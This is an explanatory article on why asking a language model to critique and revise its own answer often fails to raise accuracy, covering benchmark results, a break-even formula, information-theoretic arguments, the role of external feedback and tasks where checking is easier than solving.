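# Why asking a language model to critique its own answer often fails to improve it

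## What self-correction by prompting is, and the result to be explained

In self-correction by prompting, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) reviews an answer it has just written and then writes a new one. The user adds nothing except instructions to find what is wrong with the answer and improve it. The method needs no training and no second system, and in early 2023 it looked like an easy way to get better answers from existing models. Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the method left accuracy on reasoning questions about the same or lowered it, sometimes by a great deal. Researchers have since offered conflicting explanations for the failure, which differ on when self-correction should help.

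### How a language model produces an answer

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities at each step:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

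A language model has a probability distribution over possible answers to a question, some right and some wrong, and the rule for picking tokens determines which answer the user sees. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature (T) controls how strongly it favors probable tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Two candidate tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 keep those values at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they move to about 0.94 and 0.06, and as T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

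At temperature 1, the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Greedy decoding removes this randomness, but it chooses one token at a time, so a likely opening can still lead to a poor solution. With either method, the first answer may be worse than what the model could produce, which leaves room for self-correction to improve it.

### The loop of answer, critique and revision

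The usual procedure has three steps, which Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, call initial response generation, feedback and refinement. In symbols, with "~" for "drawn from":

- answer: y₀ ~ p( · | x)
- critique: c ~ p( · | x, y₀, instruction to review)
- revision: y₁ ~ p( · | x, y₀, c, instruction to improve)

The p is the same in all three lines because the model doesn't change between calls; only its input gets longer. The same model is both the generator that writes answers and the critic that reviews them, and the critique is sampled from p, just as the answer was. Some versions skip the written critique and ask for a revised answer directly.

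A transcript from Huang and colleagues shows the three steps with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. The question is how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and they cost $5 for four. The model first answers, correctly, that he spends $2.50 a day, or $75 in total. The next prompt is "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The model says it made a mistake and calculates $2.50 a day again, but then multiplies by 15, the number of two-day periods in the month, instead of 30. When asked for an improved answer based on the problems it found, it repeats the wrong total, $37.50.

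Self-correction can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't attend. She has invited 16 friends, and bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the four absent guests and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counts the absences twice, and answered $18. After the review, it multiplied 16 by 0.75 and got 12 bags, for a correct total of $24. But the critique had identified the mistake as the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which the question supplies. The model fixed the answer by redoing the calculation, so a successful revision does not prove that the critique was sound.

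Huang and colleagues call self-correction *intrinsic* when the model gets no help from labels, tools, other models or people. Correction with external feedback uses a signal from outside the model, such as the result of running a program, a page from a search engine or a human's comment. A known correct answer used only to decide when the model should stop revising is also external feedback, though it is easy to overlook. The distinction matters because a model that repairs its code after reading an error message has not shown that it could have found the bug by rereading. Kamoi and colleagues add that a fair test of intrinsic self-correction should start from the best first answer the model can give with the same information. If the review prompt spells out a requirement that the first prompt left vague, a gain may come from the clearer instructions.

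### Why people expected it to work

According to Kamoi and colleagues, the early work rested on the hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. Human writers and programmers revise their drafts, and the first experiments suggested that models could too. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a model answer, give feedback on its answer and refine it, for up to four rounds, on seven tasks. It reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. With GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, the share of dialogue responses that raters preferred rose from 25.4 to 74.6 percent, and the share of programs the model sped up rose from 27.3 to 36.0 percent. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had a model write down what went wrong after each failed attempt and keep the notes for the next one. This system solved 91 percent of the Python problems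 in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4.

Both papers contained reasons for caution. Mathematics was the one task where *Self-Refine* barely changed the results, with GPT-3.5 staying at 64.1 percent and GPT-4 rising from 92.9 to 93.1. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the feedback step, because ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94 percent of cases. In the question-answering experiments of Shinn and colleagues, a program checked each answer against the correct one between attempts and gave the model the result, so the model did not have to work out for itself which answers were wrong.

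### The 2023 result

In a 2024 ICLR conference paper, Huang and colleagues chose three benchmarks on which earlier work had reported gains. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems like the two above. CommonSenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, which the models had to answer from memory. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K and CommonSenseQA sets, which have 1,319 and 1,221 questions. To save money, they tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's open model Llama-2 on random samples of 200 questions from each set. They used only 100 questions from HotpotQA.

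For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the team mostly reused the prompts from the papers it was checking and sampled at temperature 1. It ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature 0, with a more neutral review prompt stating that the answer could be correct or incorrect. Each model went through at most two rounds and had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

| Model | Benchmark | First answer (%) | After one round | After two rounds |
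|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
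| Llama-2 | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Every score in the last column is lower than the corresponding score for first answers, though some of the drops are small. GPT-4-Turbo got three fewer questions right out of 200 on GSM8K and two fewer on CommonSenseQA, which could easily be chance. GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers on GSM8K to 178. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA, measured on more than a thousand questions, is far too large to be chance, and so are Llama-2's drops on both benchmarks. The safe conclusion is that self-critique did not help in any of these tests and did serious harm in some. The team also tried two other wordings of the review prompt on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and neither wording raised either model's score above that of its first answers.

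One of the losses on CommonSenseQA came from a question asking what a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person would result in. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "puncture wound". Its critique was that fencers normally use blunted swords, which ignores the word "sharp", and it changed its answer to "competition". Huang and colleagues note that the wrong options in this benchmark often have some connection with the question, so a model told to find fault can argue for one of them. GPT-3.5 changed its answers less often on GSM8K, keeping them 74.7 percent of the time. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

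Huang and colleagues also asked, more generally, why a model that can correct its answer does not give the correct answer in the first place. Their intuition was that, with a well-trained model and a good prompt, the first response is already the best one available for that prompt and decoding rule. On this view, a critique is just extra text in the prompt, and it may pull the model away from its best response.

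Anyone who expects a gain from self-correction has to say what the second pass has that the first one lacked. This doesn't prove that self-correction is impossible, because a draw at temperature 1 is not always the best a model can do, and checking a finished solution is a different task from writing one. The gains in the earlier papers did come back when the team used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the models could produce better answers for some of the questions they had missed.

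### One round of revision in numbers

When a model revises its answer, a right answer can stay right or turn wrong, and a wrong answer can turn right or stay wrong (possibly as a different wrong answer). Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, label these four cases confident, unconfident, critical and stubborn, respectively, though the labels depend only on whether each of the two answers is correct. Two rates summarise the outcomes: the damage rate d, which is the share of right answers that revision turns wrong, and the repair rate r, which is the share of wrong answers that it turns right.

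Suppose a model answers a fraction a of the questions correctly at first. Of these, a fraction 1 − d survives the revision. Of the remaining 1 − a, which were wrong, a fraction r becomes right. Adding the two groups gives

new accuracy = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

and subtracting a gives the change:

change = (1 − a)r − ad

The first term counts the gains and the second the losses. Revision therefore raises accuracy only if

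r > d · a / (1 − a)

At a = 0.9, the factor a / (1 − a) equals 9, so the repair rate must exceed nine times the damage rate for revision to raise accuracy. If the model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and revision spoils 2 percent of those answers, it loses 18 and must repair more than 18 of the 100 wrong ones for a net gain. The factor is 1 at an accuracy of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 19 at 0.95. Since the repair rate r cannot exceed 1, a model with an accuracy of 0.9 that spoils more than one in nine of its right answers will end up less accurate even if it repairs every error.

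This formula is an identity, so it holds for any procedure, including one that rewrites answers at random. The follow-up paper by the same group, *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), uses the law of total probability to derive the corresponding formula for a single question, with the probability of sampling a correct answer replacing *a*.

Yang and colleagues' results on GSM8K show how much the starting accuracy matters. Llama3-8B began at 71.0 percent, changed 8.3 percent of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 44.9 percent of its wrong answers, which raised its accuracy to 78.1 percent. GPT-4 Turbo began at 93.6 percent, changed only 3.2 percent of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 23.9 percent of its wrong answers, but its accuracy fell to 92.1 percent because it had so many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.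 With Llama3-8B's two rates and GPT-4 Turbo's starting accuracy, the formula gives a loss of almost five points instead of Llama3-8B's seven-point gain.

The formula can also bound the damage rate using only the accuracies in the 2023 table. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) applied it to the first round of GPT-4 on GSM8K, where the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong before revision, so revision repaired between zero and nine answers and spoiled between eight and 17. That puts the damage rate between 4 and 9 percent but leaves the repair rate unknown. The same reasoning gives a higher damage rate for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, where accuracy fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent in one round. Revision must have spoiled about half of the correct answers even if it repaired no wrong ones, and more than half if it repaired any.

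For a model that is usually right, then, whether revision helps depends almost entirely on leaving right answers alone. Liu and Meng (2026) independently reached the same break-even rule in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* and tested it on seven models and three benchmarks. Revision helped or did no harm to models with damage rates below about half a percent, and hurt those with higher rates.

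### What has changed since, and the explanations on offer

The 2023 accuracies come from four models that are long out of date, and newer models behave differently on some tasks. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured one round of revision in 82 combinations of model and task, using 29 open-weight models. Accuracy fell in 39 of them: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. Results for newer commercial models are also mixed. Liu and Meng found a gain of 3.4 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and a loss for GPT-5, while Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found large gains on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. A good explanation has to account for why models correct too few wrong answers or change too many right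 ones to wrong when revision fails, and allow for the cases where revision works.

One explanation, given by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, is that the critic has the same gaps in knowledge as the generator, so it misses the errors those gaps cause. *Self-Correction Bench* attributes the failure to who wrote the text, because models leave errors in their own text that they can identify in a user's. Huang and colleagues think the fundamental problem is that a model cannot reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and so chooses badly which to revise. They also suspected the review prompt, because a request to find problems can push a model off a correct answer. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) treats revision on questions with a few fixed options as little more than another random draw, which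 would make a majority vote over fresh answers the natural comparison. Tao and colleagues also defend the most general explanation, an argument from information theory that a critique the model derives only from the question and its own answer cannot reduce its uncertainty about the correct answer.

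## Whether a critique can contain new information

If Tao and colleagues are right that a critique made without outside help cannot reduce uncertainty about the correct answer, then no better model or prompt could make self-correction work, and every reported success must have relied on outside help.

### The data-processing inequality

The argument uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty about an unknown Z, in bits:

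H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Two equally likely possibilities give one bit, four give two bits, and a certainty gives zero. Mutual information, I(Z; W) = H(Z) − H(Z | W), is the average amount by which learning W reduces uncertainty about Z. Now suppose someone computes V from W, perhaps with random numbers that have nothing to do with Z. The data-processing inequality states that V cannot be more informative about Z than W was:

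I(Z; V) ≤ I(Z; W)

A summary of a witness statement, for example, can lose facts about the crime but cannot add any.

For self-correction, let Z be the correct answer and θ the model's weights. The model computes its first answer y₀ from the question x, θ and random draws, then computes the critique c from x, θ, y₀ and more random draws. Anyone who already has x and θ therefore learns nothing about Z by reading y₀ and c:

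H(Z | x, θ, y₀, c) = H(Z | x, θ)

*Probe Before You Preach* (2026) proves the same result for a chain of thought (reasoning that a model writes out before answering). The paper is about identifying the misconception behind a school student's algebra answer when several misconceptions lead to the same one. In a simpler case, a pupil who writes that 2² is 4 may understand squares or may think that squaring means doubling. A model couldn't find out which, however long it reasoned, because the answer fits both. Asking the pupil for 3² would settle it, since doubling would give 6 instead of 9.

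Fano's inequality, which *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) applies to questions that combine several facts, turns missing information into a minimum error rate. If there are k possible answers and H bits of uncertainty remain, the error rate e of any guesser must satisfy

H ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(k − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. With two equally likely explanations of the pupil's answer, H is 1 and k is 2, so e must be one half. With four options and one bit of uncertainty, the minimum is about 19 percent. A critique leaves H unchanged, so it leaves the minimum unchanged too.

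*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) extends the argument to a model that trains on its own output. Such a loop can't gain information about a skill the model lacks without outside data or a check against the truth.

### Why the theorem proves too little

The pupil in the example lacks a fact, and a model may likewise never have learned the fact that a HotpotQA question asks for. But a GSM8K word problem contains everything needed to solve it, so H(Z | x) is zero before the model writes anything. Both sides of the equation for self-correction are then zero, as is Fano's minimum error rate, and the critique has no missing information to add. Models still get such problems wrong, so something that entropy does not measure must cause those errors.

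Entropy doesn't account for the work of calculation. The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, and it fully determines them. A reader who can't factor it knows only that the smaller prime is one of the 24 primes up to 89. If all 24 seem equally likely, the reader has 4.6 bits of uncertainty. H(Z | x) describes only an ideal reasoner with unlimited time, who has no uncertainty.

The same theorem would make every proof and calculation uninformative. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a paradox. Deterministic processing cannot add information in the classical sense, yet mathematicians learn new theorems by reasoning from axioms, and the game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, given only the rules. The paper resolves the paradox by limiting the observer's computing power. A long calculation can then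 reveal structure that the observer could not detect before.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a small example that puts numbers on this. Exactly one of n positions in a list holds a 1, and the rest hold zeros. The list fixes the position completely, but a searcher who has inspected b entries has gained only

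log₂ n − ((n − b) / n) · log₂(n − b)

bits. With eight entries, that is nothing at the start, 2 bits after four inspections and the full 3 bits after seven. The searcher has broken no law, since the total never passes the 3 bits that the list contained from the beginning. Zenil and his co-authors separate this kind of progress from progress that comes from new evidence, such as a measurement or an independent check. A model reviewing its own answer can't get new evidence, but it can go on searching.

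Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, makes a stronger version of the argument, that information is lost at each step. His theorem assumes that a system reads the evidence once and that each later step receives only the previous step's output. Shin counts self-critique in the style of *Reflexion* among the systems his theorem may cover. In the loop described earlier, however, the question stays in the prompt during both critique and revision, so the model can reread whatever its first answer left out, and Shin's own conditions exclude systems that supply the evidence again at each round. His experiments, in which copies of a model debated a claim, also showed a larger decline in reasoning than in accuracy. One set-up kept 88 percent of its baseline accuracy, while a score for how well the evidence supported the reasoning fell by 43 percent.

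### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a measure that takes the reader's abilities into account. Let 𝒱 be the set of prediction rules that a reader is able to apply, where each rule f turns an input x into a probability for every possible z. The reader's uncertainty is the average surprise under the best rule in the set:

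H_𝒱(Z | X) = min over f in 𝒱 of the average of −log₂ f[x](z)

Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty that comes from seeing X:

I_𝒱(X → Z) = H_𝒱(Z) − H_𝒱(Z | X)

If 𝒱 contains every possible rule, the result is ordinary mutual information. Otherwise, processing can create usable information, and the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Xu and his co-authors give the example of an encrypted message. Given the public key and unlimited computing time, anyone could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions carry the same information in the classical sense. But a program that analyses ordinary language can use the plain text and can do almost nothing with the encrypted version.

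A critique could help a generator in the same way. Suppose a reader can subtract and multiply but cannot factor large numbers, and someone points out that 8,051 is 90² − 7². That equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97. The number already determines everything in the hint, yet the hint reduces the reader's uncertainty about the factors from 4.6 bits to zero.

There is experimental evidence that a model can benefit from text it writes for itself. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT factual questions from AmbigNQ. It answered 36.0 percent exactly right when it replied directly and 51.8 percent when it first wrote out its reasoning. The worked examples in the two prompts also differed, so the reasoning may not account for the whole gain, but under a strict "no information" rule it could not have helped at all. The result also suggests why a later critique may add little. The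 first prompt that Huang and colleagues used for GSM8K already asked the model to explain its reasoning, so the first answer already had the easiest gains from writing things out, and the critique had to supply a step that a full written solution had missed.

Unlike the data-processing inequality, usable information can also explain why a critique might make an answer worse. Xu and colleagues prove that side information never makes a reader worse off as long as the reader can ignore it and predict as before, a condition they call *optional ignorance*. A language model with fixed weights is not guaranteed to meet this condition, because a critique in the prompt changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow, whether or not the critique is any good. So Huang and colleagues were right that a critique can lead a model away from its best response. But a model with limited computation per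 token may not have reached that response on its first attempt.

Tao and colleagues tested their claim by comparing the probability of a correct answer before and after revision. Their score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 counts as −0.09 bits. They acknowledge that this is a rescaling of accuracy and not separate evidence. On MalAlgoQA, where the task is to pick which of four rationales led to a given answer to a maths problem, five models scored at or slightly below zero. When the same models guessed a film reviewer's rating from the text of the review, the squared error of all five rose by 5 to 29 percent after revision.

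When people did the same tasks under the same instructions, their average accuracy on MalAlgoQA rose from 83 to 88 percent, and their squared error on the film ratings fell by 18 percent. Some of the second passes that Tao and colleagues collected were reviews of a colleague's answer, which bring in outside information, so these figures may overstate what people gain from rereading their own work. But the data-processing inequality applies to people as much as to models. If it were the reason revision fails, a person who checked a sum twice would gain nothing either. The difference between people and models has to come from how they use the second pass.

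### What the successful loops had that the first prompt lacked

The theorem doesn't rule out success, but it gives a reason to check any reported gain by comparing all the inputs to the review step with the contents of the first prompt. In many of the early successes, the review step included something the first prompt did not.

An answer key gives the model new information. When Huang and colleagues used the correct answer (the oracle label) to decide when to stop revising, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent. Without the label, the model lost about half of its correct answers. The label prevents the model from revising answers that are already correct, so any repair raises accuracy. For a model that is right 75.8 percent of the time, learning whether an answer is right gives 0.8 bits of information on average.

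The label also makes random guessing effective. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that knew its first choice was wrong and guessed among the other four would be right a quarter of the time, or half the time if it had a second try. Two rounds of guessing would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8 to 87.9 percent, close to what it achieved with its critiques. GPT-4 did worse with its critiques than it would have done by guessing. Its accuracy on a sample of 200 questions rose from 82.0 to 85.5 percent, so it corrected seven of its 36 errors, while two rounds of guessing would have corrected about 18.

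Random guessing can't explain the results on GSM8K, where the answer is a number rather than one of a few listed options. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent with the label, which means it corrected about a third of its errors. The model could evidently reach the right answer to those problems, although sampling another answer might have solved some of them without any critique.

Tao and colleagues tested how much a correctness label helps on its own by telling each model whether its MalAlgoQA answer was right and then asking it to reconsider. A model told that its answer was wrong had three options left, so a random guess would be right 33.3 percent of the time. Mistral Large corrected 17.1 percent of its errors, Llama 3.1 405B 16.8, GPT-4o 33.4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2 and DeepSeek-R1 41.3. All five models were still 1.1 to 7.4 points more accurate than when they revised without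 the label, and they kept at least 97 percent of their right answers. For Mistral Large and Llama, the label helped mainly by stopping them from changing right answers to wrong ones.

A request for critique can add information by describing the task more fully than the first prompt did. CommonGen-Hard, one of the seven tasks in *Self-Refine*, requires a coherent text that uses all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The original first prompt did not make clear that every concept had to appear. In the feedback step, the model was asked which concepts were missing, and coverage rose from 44.0 to 67.0 percent. Huang and colleagues reran the experiment with a later version of GPT-3.5 and saw a rise from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. When they added an instruction to the first prompt to include all of the concepts, coverage on the first attempt was 81.8 percent. Applying the original self-correction procedure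 to those answers lowered it to 75.1 percent. The improved first prompt required one call to the model, compared with seven for the self-correction loop.

Kamoi and colleagues found this problem in several well-known papers. They call a test of self-correction unfair if it does not start from the model's best first answer, and unrealistic if it uses an answer key or other information that nobody would have in practice. By this standard, *Reflexion*'s question-answering experiment and a method called RCI were unrealistic. *Self-Refine* was unfair because some of the worked examples in its first prompts did not match the task. The revision step in Constitutional AI, a method for training models to avoid harmful responses, was also unfair because the first prompt did not include an instruction to be harmless. A test is unfair in the same way if the model can use a search engine only during review,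 since it could have searched before answering. This objection does not apply to a code interpreter, because there is no program to run until the model has written one.

In the literature up to May 2024, the survey found no major study in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction on general tasks under fair conditions. The exception was tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check, such as a list of names that the model can verify one at a time. Later gains on satisfiability puzzles also fall under this exception. The survey reported a lack of evidence, which leaves open whether a fair test would have succeeded.

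A request for revision can name a criterion. In moral self-correction, a model is told to avoid bias or harm and then revises its answer. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite stereotypes, using only the questions that give too little information for an answer. A typical one describes an old person and a young one and asks which of them is bad with phones, and the right response is that nobody can tell. After five rounds with an instruction not to rely on bias or stereotypes, the open model Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 58.6 to 87.0 percent on questions about age and from 69.4 to 88.1 percent on questions about disability.

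These gains are large, but the instruction nearly gives away the answer. The correct option is "unknown" on every item, so a model that only learned to prefer that option would score perfectly. The same researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised its own faults, using a different task in which it had to complete text without toxic language. They showed it two of its responses from one self-correction run and asked which was less toxic. It chose correctly less often than its revisions had reduced toxicity. This counts against a suggestion by Huang and colleagues that self-correction works for safety because models can judge whether a response is inappropriate.

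*On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, shows the role of the instruction more clearly. Its first round of self-correction added the instruction to the original question, so the model was giving a first answer to a fuller prompt. On the bias questions, performance peaked in that round and then stayed level, so rereading earlier answers added nothing. But when the task was to remove toxic language from free text, scores kept improving for about six rounds, so an instruction in the first prompt can't be the whole explanation there.

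**Tools.** *CRITIC* let models check their answers with a web search, a Python interpreter or an automatic toxicity scorer before revising. Gou and colleagues also ran the loop with the tool's output removed, which makes the experiment a direct test of where the gain comes from. The results for ChatGPT were:

| Task | Measure | First answer | Revised with tool | Revised without tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
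| Three factual question sets | Average word overlap with the correct answer (F1) | 62.1 | 69.8 | 64.4 |
| Toxicity reduction | Chance of a toxic text in 25 attempts (%, lower is better) | 19.2 | 4.0 | 22.3 |
| GSM8K | Accuracy (%) | 72.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | Accuracy (%) | 82.0 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| TabMWP (problems with tables) | Accuracy (%) | 75.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 |

On factual questions, most of the gain comes from the search results, which can contain facts that are missing from the model's weights and that rereading could not supply. Searching after drafting also worked better than searching along the way. ChatGPT's average score was 8.2 points higher with *CRITIC* than with ReAct, which mixes searching with reasoning before drafting an answer. A draft gives the model a specific claim to look up, so even a wrong first answer can help if it leads to the right page.

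The toxicity result needs more caution, because the scorer that supplied the feedback also measured the outcome. The model received a score after each attempt and kept revising until the score was good. Without the scorer, revision made the texts slightly more toxic.

The mathematics results fit the "no information" account least well. In these tests, the model writes a short program for each problem, and the tool reports error messages and results. Without those reports, ChatGPT still improved by 4.5 points on GSM8K, compared with 5.7 with them, and by 12 points on TabMWP, compared with 14. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, lost 1.8 points on GSM8K without the reports but still gained 20.3 on TabMWP. Some of this may be another case of unequal prompts, because the review prompt included worked examples of critiques. Some may also be luck, because the revisions were sampled randomly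 while the first programs came from greedy decoding. Even so, the models found better programs for many of the TabMWP problems without receiving any new facts about them.

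## Tasks where checking is easier than solving

Rereading an answer pays only if the model judges solutions better than it produces them. For some problems there is a good reason to expect this, because a proposed solution takes far less work to check than to find. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the standard example. A SAT problem is a list of conditions, called clauses, on variables that can each be true or false, and the task is to find values that satisfy every clause. Take three variables, A, B and C, and four clauses:

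1. A, or B
2. not A, or C
3. not B, or C
4. not A, or not C

Suppose a model proposes that A is true, B is false and C is true. Clause 1 holds because A is true, and clauses 2 and 3 hold because C is true. Clause 4 fails because it requires at least one of A and C to be false. These four short checks show that the proposal is wrong and which clause it violates.

Repairing the assignment takes more thought. Making C false breaks clause 2, and making A false breaks clause 1 unless B also becomes true. Changing both A and B gives A false, B true and C true, the only one of the eight possible assignments that satisfies every clause.

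Each extra variable doubles the number of possible assignments, while the work of checking one assignment grows only with the length of the list of clauses. Stav and colleagues print a problem with 19 variables and 40 clauses. It has 524,288 possible assignments, but checking any one of them means reading only 40 clauses. Every known method for solving SAT needs exponentially many steps in the worst case. Like the hint for factoring 8,051, a violated clause is information the solver can use.

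### The generation–verification gap

Song and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity that can be measured for a particular model. Let p(y | x) be the model's distribution over answers, and let J(p) be its accuracy. The same model then scores its own answers, and a rule w turns each score into a weight, for instance 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the probabilities by these weights and rescaling gives a new distribution, p_w. The generation–verification gap is the difference in accuracy:

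gap = J(p_w) − J(p)

A relative version divides this by 1 − J(p), the room for improvement, so that strong and weak models can be compared.

The simplest case is a critic that only accepts or rejects. Suppose the generator is right a fraction a of the time, and the critic accepts a fraction t of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones (its false acceptance rate). Among the answers it accepts, the share that are right is

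a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

This is higher than a whenever t is greater than f. With a = 0.6, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, accuracy rises from 60 to about 82 percent, a gap of 22 points and a relative gap of 0.55. So even a fairly poor critic can improve accuracy when used as a filter, provided the generator can keep drawing new answers until one passes. Revision is harder because the model has to write a better answer instead of choosing among existing ones, and it can spoil an answer that was already right. A positive gap therefore doesn't guarantee that self-correction will work.

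Song and colleagues measured the gap by drawing 128 answers per question from base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They found a gap on GSM8K, and its relative size grew with the computing power used to train the model. The gap was close to zero on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. On 4×4 Sudoku, only the largest models showed a gap. A computer can easily check a Sudoku of any size, so the smaller models' failure shows that how easy an answer is to check depends partly on the model doing the checking.

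Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar division in a study of 37 models and nine benchmarks. Filtering helped most on SAT, Sudoku and two sets of maths problems. It helped less on questions about science or everyday life, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. (The same is true of many questions about images.)

For some facts, checking an answer may still be easier than recalling it. A person who can't recall a country's capital may recognise it when they hear it, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) argues that language models show a similar gap between recall and recognition. The paper attributes the lack of a gap on Natural Questions to how well training data covers the facts in that benchmark.

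Lu and colleagues found that models gained little from filtering their own answers on any of the tasks, and that the strongest reasoning models gained least. They suspected that these models had already checked their work while solving the problem, so they searched the first answers for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". These appeared in 96 percent of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73 percent of those from DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2 percent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Such phrases don't show that a check succeeded, but the pattern would explain why the gap can grow with model size and then shrink once a model is trained to check as it goes.

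### GPT-4 as a critic of easy-to-check solutions

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on tasks whose answers a short program can check, but easy checking was not enough for GPT-4 to do well. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring requires a colour for each point in a network so that no two linked points match. Blocksworld requires a sequence of moves that rearranges a set of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the words for actions and conditions disguised.

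GPT-4 wrote an answer and then judged it in a separate call. If it found a fault, it tried again with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In a second version of this loop, a program checked the answers and reported the first error. In a third version, GPT-4 received no critique. It answered the original question up to 15 times, and the program stopped it at the first correct answer. Each task had 100 problems.

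| Task | Single answer (%) | Self-critique | Program reports first error | Program picks from 15 fresh answers | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted | Right answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 | 6.5 | 95.8 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 0.5 | 97.1 |

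Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld, and even there it did much worse than the checking program. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) had reported nearly the same Blocksworld scores, 55 percent with self-critique and 88 percent with the program, and attributed the gap to wrong plans that the critic accepted. In graph colouring, GPT-4 instead rejected almost every correct colouring, so the loop discarded correct answers and ended on later, worse ones. GPT-4 accepted 4.2 percent of correct colourings and 6.5 percent of wrong ones, so its verdicts were useless even as a filter.

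The fresh-answer column also shows that the written criticism contributed little on three of the four tasks. On those three, 15 independent attempts with a reliable checker did about as well as detailed feedback or came within ten points of it. Knowing the first error made a large difference only in Blocksworld.

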